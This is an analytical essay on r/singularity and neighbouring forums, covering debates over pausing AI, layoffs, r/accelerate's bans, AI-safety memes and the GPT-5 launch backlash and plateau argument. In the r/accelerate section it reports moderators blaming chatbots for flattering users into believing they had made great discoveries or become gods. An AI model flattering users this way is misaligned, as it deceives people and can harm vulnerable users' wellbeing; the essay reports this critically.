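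Whether a delay would save lives depends on what it would achieve. Suppose, generously, that superhuman AI would stop all deaths the moment it arrived. About 60 million people would then die during a year's delay, or roughly 0.7 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, it would save more lives than it lost, even without counting future generations. But if companies spent the year building larger models in secret, or if a less careful country took the lead, the delay might save nobody. So the two sides could agree on the value of every life and still disagree about a pause, because they disagree about what people would do with the time.

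Someone who has just lost a job also sees the hope of freedom from work differently. The top thread in the AI News edition for 2–3 April, *not much happened today* (2025), came from a graphic designer who felt that a degree and nearly ten years of experience had gone "down the drain" (3,394, with 672 comments). Another (2,628, with 601 comments) came from a laid-off content writer whose employer had given 60 percent of the work to AI. One commenter objected to a technology that would "do it faster with less people for more money". Either thread may come from r/ChatGPT or another pooled subreddit. Many accelerationists share the worry these threads express, but tend to see it as a problem of the transition.

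### r/accelerate and its bans

Accelerationists who found r/singularity too negative could go to r/accelerate, which began as a pro-AI alternative. Its exact founding date is unclear, but it was active by May 2025. Notifier's list has an unnamed entry that is almost certainly r/accelerate, with 30,911 members on 9 January 2026, or one for every 123 members of r/singularity. The entry's description begins "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" and calls the forum a community of singularitarians and "AI Maximalist" members.

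An even stricter forum on the same list, with 125 members, bans "decels or neutrals". It is meant as an alternative to r/singularity and three other technology subreddits that it calls "overpopulated" with users it doesn't want.

r/accelerate excluded opponents of AI, and in 2025 its moderators announced that they had also been banning users who believed, after long conversations with chatbots, that they had made an incredible discovery or had "created a god or become a god". 404 Media reported that the moderators had seen an "uptick" of such users that month. The moderator who wrote the announcement blamed the chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery).

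Such a blunt warning about AI products is striking from a forum for AI enthusiasts. But the moderators were judging strangers by their posts and calling them "schizoposters", an insult, so their hundred or more bans don't show how many people were ill. r/accelerate may also have attracted more of these users than other forums, because its rules kept out many of the sceptics who would have argued with them.

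### Kat Woods and the "safety-pilled" forum

Some people welcomed the change in r/singularity that accelerationists complained about. A LessWrong commenter wrote that the forum had lately become "much more safety-pilled compared to six months ago", meaning that more of its users took the dangers of AI seriously. The comment almost certainly dates from January 2025, so the change it describes happened in the second half of 2024, too early for R1 or *AI 2027* to have caused it.

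The commenter was replying to a complaint about Kat Woods, a co-founder of the AI safety organisation Nonlinear, who was posting memes and short arguments about AI risk in several AI subreddits. The complainant found the posts unfunny and feared that bad memes would put people off AI safety, as some vegans think the animal-rights group PETA puts people off veganism. Others on LessWrong called the complaint bullying because it named Woods in the headline and appeared on a different site from her posts. The commenter who had praised r/singularity called the complaint bait that would split communities just as they were coming together.

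In a later reply, the complaint's author agreed that AI safety was pressing but objected to memes that made every doubt about the danger look stupid, when careful people had found the question hard. Supporters had cited the posts' high scores as a sign that Reddit liked them. The author answered that people who dislike such posts leave, so the votes come from those who stay. The author also thought the AI subreddits had grown more alike over the previous six months, partly because of prolific posters such as Woods, but knew of no way to see a subreddit's past front pages.

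One such page survives, the copy from the spring of 2024. It lists 22 posts, and none of their titles mentions AI killing people or escaping control. One poster asked whether "luddites" would stop being angry about AI art if artists received royalties. Posters worried mainly about governments and companies, including who might get hold of a person's chatbot conversations. The page covers only one day, but it fits the commenter's impression that the forum used to be less concerned with safety.

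The change that accelerationists complained about and LessWrong users welcomed was therefore probably real, though neither side measured it. The most likely cause is the influx of new members in 2024, most of whom had no particular attachment to the idea of a singularity. Woods and other safety advocates may have added to it, and r/accelerate may have too, once it was running. So few of r/singularity's members post or comment that the forum could lose much of its optimism if a few hundred of its keenest accelerationists began posting elsewhere.

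## Why did GPT-5 disappoint, and was the disappointment justified?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and took almost two and a half years to release a model called GPT-5. GPT-3 had been the first of the series that many people found useful, and GPT-4 could pass a bar exam and help programmers, so users expected GPT-5 to be another improvement of that size. Altman encouraged this expectation by describing GPT-5 to journalists as "something that I just don't wanna ever have to go back from" and comparing it to the first iPhone with a high-resolution screen (Field, 2025, *GPT-5 failed the hype test*). The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in Star Wars.

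The scored Reddit threads from launch week, like the DeepSeek threads, come from a machine-made, pooled digest. In the AI News (2025) edition for 6–7 August, a thread announcing that GPT-5 would launch within hours scored 2,302. Some commenters complained that ChatGPT had slowed down, as they thought it did before every big release, and others advised against using any new model on its first day. When GitHub briefly published a description of GPT-5 too early, commenters dismissed it as vague marketing.

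The highest-scoring thread in that edition, "These GPT-5 numbers are insane!" (score 10,022, with 236 comments), was a joke. The program couldn't read the image, which was probably a bar chart of the version numbers, because commenters on two similar posts worked out that 5 is only 11 percent more than 4.5 and 25 percent more than 4. The program incorrectly treated the 11 percent as a gain in performance.

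### The launch and the retreat

Until 7 August, ChatGPT's subscribers chose from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. The technology analyst Benedict Evans called this menu "much-mocked", since users had to know which model suited their task. OpenAI replaced it with a single system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each question to one of the two. People on the $20 plan could still choose the slower model, GPT-5 Thinking, but only 200 times a week. OpenAI removed the older models from their menus without notice.

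The livestream included misdrawn charts. On one chart of coding scores, the bar for GPT-5's 52.8 percent, its result without reasoning, was taller than the bar for o3's 69.1 percent. On another, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. OpenAI later corrected the charts on its blog.

Researchers also questioned the main coding result, 74.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI had run only 477 of them. If GPT-5 had failed all the others, its score would have been

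0.749 × 477 ÷ 500 = 71.5 percent

That would put it slightly behind Anthropic's best model instead of level with it.

The router also broke on the first day, so some questions that needed the reasoning model went to the fast one. According to AI News (2025) for 7–8 August, Altman promised to fix it, show users which model was answering, double the limit on reasoning requests and bring back GPT-4o for paying users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that by Sunday 10 August he was promising 3,000 reasoning requests a week. A user on r/LocalLLaMA had counted 2,900 a week under the old system. The complaint about limits was therefore fair, and OpenAI gave way on it within three days.

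### Missing GPT-4o or doubting progress

Some users were unhappy because they had lost a model they liked or relied on, and others because they thought GPT-5 showed that AI progress had slowed. These two complaints are easy to confuse. The table lists some of the larger threads from both editions, any of which may come from a subreddit other than r/singularity.

| Thread title, some shortened | Edition | Score | Comments |
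|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the livestream for those that couldn't be bothered | 6–7 August | 2,376 | 108 |
| Google is going to cook them soon | 6–7 August | 1,014 | 215 |
| One of the most awkward and stilted tech presentations | 6–7 August | 776 | 172 |
| Not a huge leap forward - Gary Marcus on gpt 5 | 6–7 August | 727 | 274 |
| GPT-5 Announcement Megathread | 6–7 August | 459 | 646 |
| OpenAI just pulled the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history | 7–8 August | 6,073 | 2,880 |
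| Deleted my subscription after two years | 7–8 August | 5,343 | 884 |
| GPT5 is horrible | 7–8 August | 4,656 | 1,724 |
| GPT-5 scores a poor 56.7% on SimpleBench | 7–8 August | 694 | 148 |
| GPT-5 Can't Do Basic Math | 7–8 August | 518 | 189 |

During and just after the livestream, users mostly talked about the charts, the stiff presenters and the small improvement. In the megathread, commenters asked how anyone could trust OpenAI's results if nobody there had noticed the mislabelled bars. A commenter on the "Summary" thread raised the possibility of an AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapse. In a thread about the verdict of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, one user called GPT-5 "o4 Refurbished".

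Commenters in the Google thread, by contrast, thought Google would overtake OpenAI because it had more data, more computing power and a stronger research record. They were disappointed in OpenAI but still expected AI to advance quickly.

By the next day, the loss of the old models was drawing far more attention than anything else. Seven threads in that edition attacked the removal or GPT-5 itself, with a combined score of 18,765 and 6,422 comments. Three threads about test results and arithmetic had a combined score of 1,356 and 358 comments. In the "bait-and-switch" post, a user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". Others objected for practical reasons, such as having used one model for creative writing and another to check facts.

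These totals can't show what r/singularity thought, because r/ChatGPT is several times larger and, according to Platformer, was where complaints about the missing models filled the subreddit. Reddit AI Summary's *Afternoon AI Roundup (08/23)* (2025) provides a little evidence because it labels each thread's subreddit. It listed complaints about GPT models under r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT, while the r/singularity thread among its five most popular was about whether China would win the race in robotics. But the digest covered only twelve hours, two weeks after the launch.

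Doubts about AI progress, or at least OpenAI's, were probably the main complaint on r/singularity. This is mostly an inference from the forum's interest in launches as evidence about AGI, though many of its users must have used GPT-4o every day.

On the product subreddits, users were clearly complaining about the product. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points after GPT-5 and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3, the worst result for any OpenAI model. Complaints that became more common included removed features, forced upgrades, inconsistent behaviour and worse performance. People who complain about these things think their chatbot has got worse, which isn't the same as thinking AI research has stalled. The mood partly recovered after GPT-5.1 came out in November, mainly because the old complaints faded, as users weren't especially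 enthusiastic about the new model.

Some commentators confused the two complaints. Users wanted GPT-4o back because they liked how it wrote or had built their work around it, even though it was weaker than o3 on almost every test of reasoning. A columnist was therefore wrong, in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, to take the return of the older models as a sign of "a plateau in technical development".

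### The case for a plateau

People who thought progress had stalled could cite several benchmark results. GPT-5 scored 9.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, scored 15.9 percent. GPT-5 was only 3 percent better than o3 at reproducing the results of scientific papers, and it showed no significant gain on two tests of software work. It came fifth on SimpleBench, which uses trick questions about everyday situations, behind Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

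Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* offered an explanation for why progress might have slowed. It compared pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to building a car, and the later stages of training to modifying it for better performance. In this analogy, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 was a sports car. Newport argued that when bigger pre-training runs stopped producing better models, companies began using later training to improve the models they had. A sceptic could add that OpenAI had good reason to save the name GPT-5 for a much larger and better model, and that it would have released one if it could.

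Altman blamed a shortage of chips. He said OpenAI could have built another giant model but could not have served it to everyone who wanted it, so it had aimed for one that was cheap to run. The research group Epoch AI suggested that GPT-5 had broken the pattern of each generation using about a hundred times as much computing power for training as the last. If so, GPT-5 was a poor test of whether scaling still worked.

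That doesn't fully answer Newport. OpenAI had released a much larger model, GPT-4.5, in February, and it had underwhelmed people too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a substantially better pre-trained model. He took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The sceptics may have been right that one method was giving weaker returns, but that didn't mean AI as a whole had stopped improving.

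### What the plateau argument left out

Much of the improvement was in price. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, compared with $75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In the thread "All this hype just to match Opus" (376, with 155 comments), some commenters replied that the achievement was matching Opus at about an eighth of the price. The saving could be smaller in practice, since one developer found that GPT-5 used four to five times as many tokens as the older GPT-4.1 on the same image tasks.

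GPT-5 also made fewer false statements in several early tests, which matters more to someone relying on its answers than a few points on a puzzle benchmark. It set a record of 24.8 percent on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. It could also handle longer tasks, with the evaluation group METR putting its time horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes, up from an hour and a half for o3. Since o3 had come out less than four months earlier, this was a rate of doubling about every six months, slightly faster than the average since 2019.

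The routing failure made GPT-5 look worse than it was. In the thread about basic mathematics, commenters reported that GPT-5 Thinking got the sum right and suspected that the router had sent the question to a weaker model. A user on r/LocalLLaMA asked GPT-5 in five separate conversations to count the letters in "blueberry", a kind of question that language models had often got wrong, and it answered correctly every time. These anecdotes prove little either way, but many people who said they had tested GPT-5 had tested only its fast model.

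The comparison with GPT-4 was the most misleading part of the argument. Many people compared the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but they measured GPT-5 against o3, which had come out in April. Peter Wildeford's *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* argued that o1 and o3 had already given people the shocks they were waiting for. If OpenAI had gone straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5, users would have seen the first reasoning model and far better coding and mathematics on the same day.

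### Two readings from outside the forum

Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* argued that people were underrating GPT-5 for much the same reasons they had overrated R1 in January. R1 had a free app that showed its reasoning, and people associated it with a misleadingly low cost. GPT-5 had tight usage limits, a broken router and a name that led people to assume OpenAI had spent a fortune scaling it up. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release, but thought the reasoning versions were the best models available. He worried most about officials in Washington, some of whom were concluding that they could stop thinking about AGI.

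He also quoted the researcher Daniel Eth, who predicted that the story could change from AI hitting a wall to OpenAI losing its lead if another company soon released a better model. Commenters in the Google thread had already concluded on launch day that OpenAI was losing its lead.

Greenblatt, unlike Mowshowitz, pushed his timeline back. At the start of 2025 he put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 at about 25 percent, and in August he lowered it to 15. Yet he calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024 and the longer-run average of 210. He lowered his estimate because he had thought an even faster year was plausible, with time horizons reaching eight hours by August. In a reply to a reader published by Redwood Research, he explained that most of the change came from the year as a whole and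 that GPT-5 only prompted him to write it up.

He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days from then on, and to reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. The arithmetic is easy to check. Two working weeks are 80 hours, about 35 times GPT-5's time horizon, which takes a little over five doublings:

5.1 × 170 days ≈ 870 days, or almost two and a half years

Greenblatt's reasoning shows how someone could be justifiably disappointed in August 2025 without believing that AI progress had plateaued. GPT-5 gave r/singularity users who had expected AGI by the end of the year good reason to revise that date, but someone who had expected steady improvement learned very little from it.

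### What happened next

The ARC-AGI-2 result was out of date within months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 percent in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent in December, more than five times GPT-5's score in August.

Agents also improved. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalled the pessimism of October 2025, when the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, Karpathy and many other programmers found they could hand substantial projects to agents. Wiblin noted that GPT-5 had been exactly on the existing trend, though the public saw it as a flop.

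By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time implied a time horizon of about nine hours by then, so even he seems to have underestimated progress. In April, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had already raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 to a bit below 30 percent, above his estimate from before GPT-5 came out.

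Progress in mathematics was even harder to reconcile with a plateau. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of falling for company hype, but his forecasts for the end of 2026 were too cautious. Experts, professional forecasters and the public had all expected slower progress. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

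The claim that AI had reached a plateau in August 2025 was therefore wrong. A narrower worry remained, because the fastest gains came in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Wiblin pointed out that AI still struggled to run a small business, with its staff, suppliers and paperwork, and that the tasks METR uses are much tidier than most jobs.

Not every sceptic relied on GPT-5 as evidence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that anyone drawn to their view by disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood that view. They argue that society takes decades to absorb a powerful technology, which could be true however quickly the models improve.

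### The forum's mood by December

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, but the comments aren't available for any r/singularity thread about it. The surviving daily digests from the end of December don't include scores and are too unreliable to show a change of mood. Wiblin's account of gloom in October and excitement by December is about programmers and the technology industry, and he doesn't mention the forum.

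r/singularity probably became more optimistic too. Its users followed the same releases, and Gemini 3 gave anyone who had backed Google in August reason to feel vindicated. It also removed the simplest argument for a plateau, that the leading company's best effort had barely moved the scores. Users angry about losing GPT-4o had less reason to cheer up, since a better model from Google didn't bring it back.

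The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem* is the next account of the forum itself, a newsletter article from about May 2026 covering a month of r/singularity. It described arguments over a robot that had beaten the human half-marathon time, AI-made film clips, cyberattacks, and who would own the wealth if machines did the work. Users were asking what would happen once AI was capable, as well as whether it was still getting smarter. If many of them had believed the previous August that AI had reached a plateau, most had evidently stopped believing it by spring, though some may have stopped well before December.
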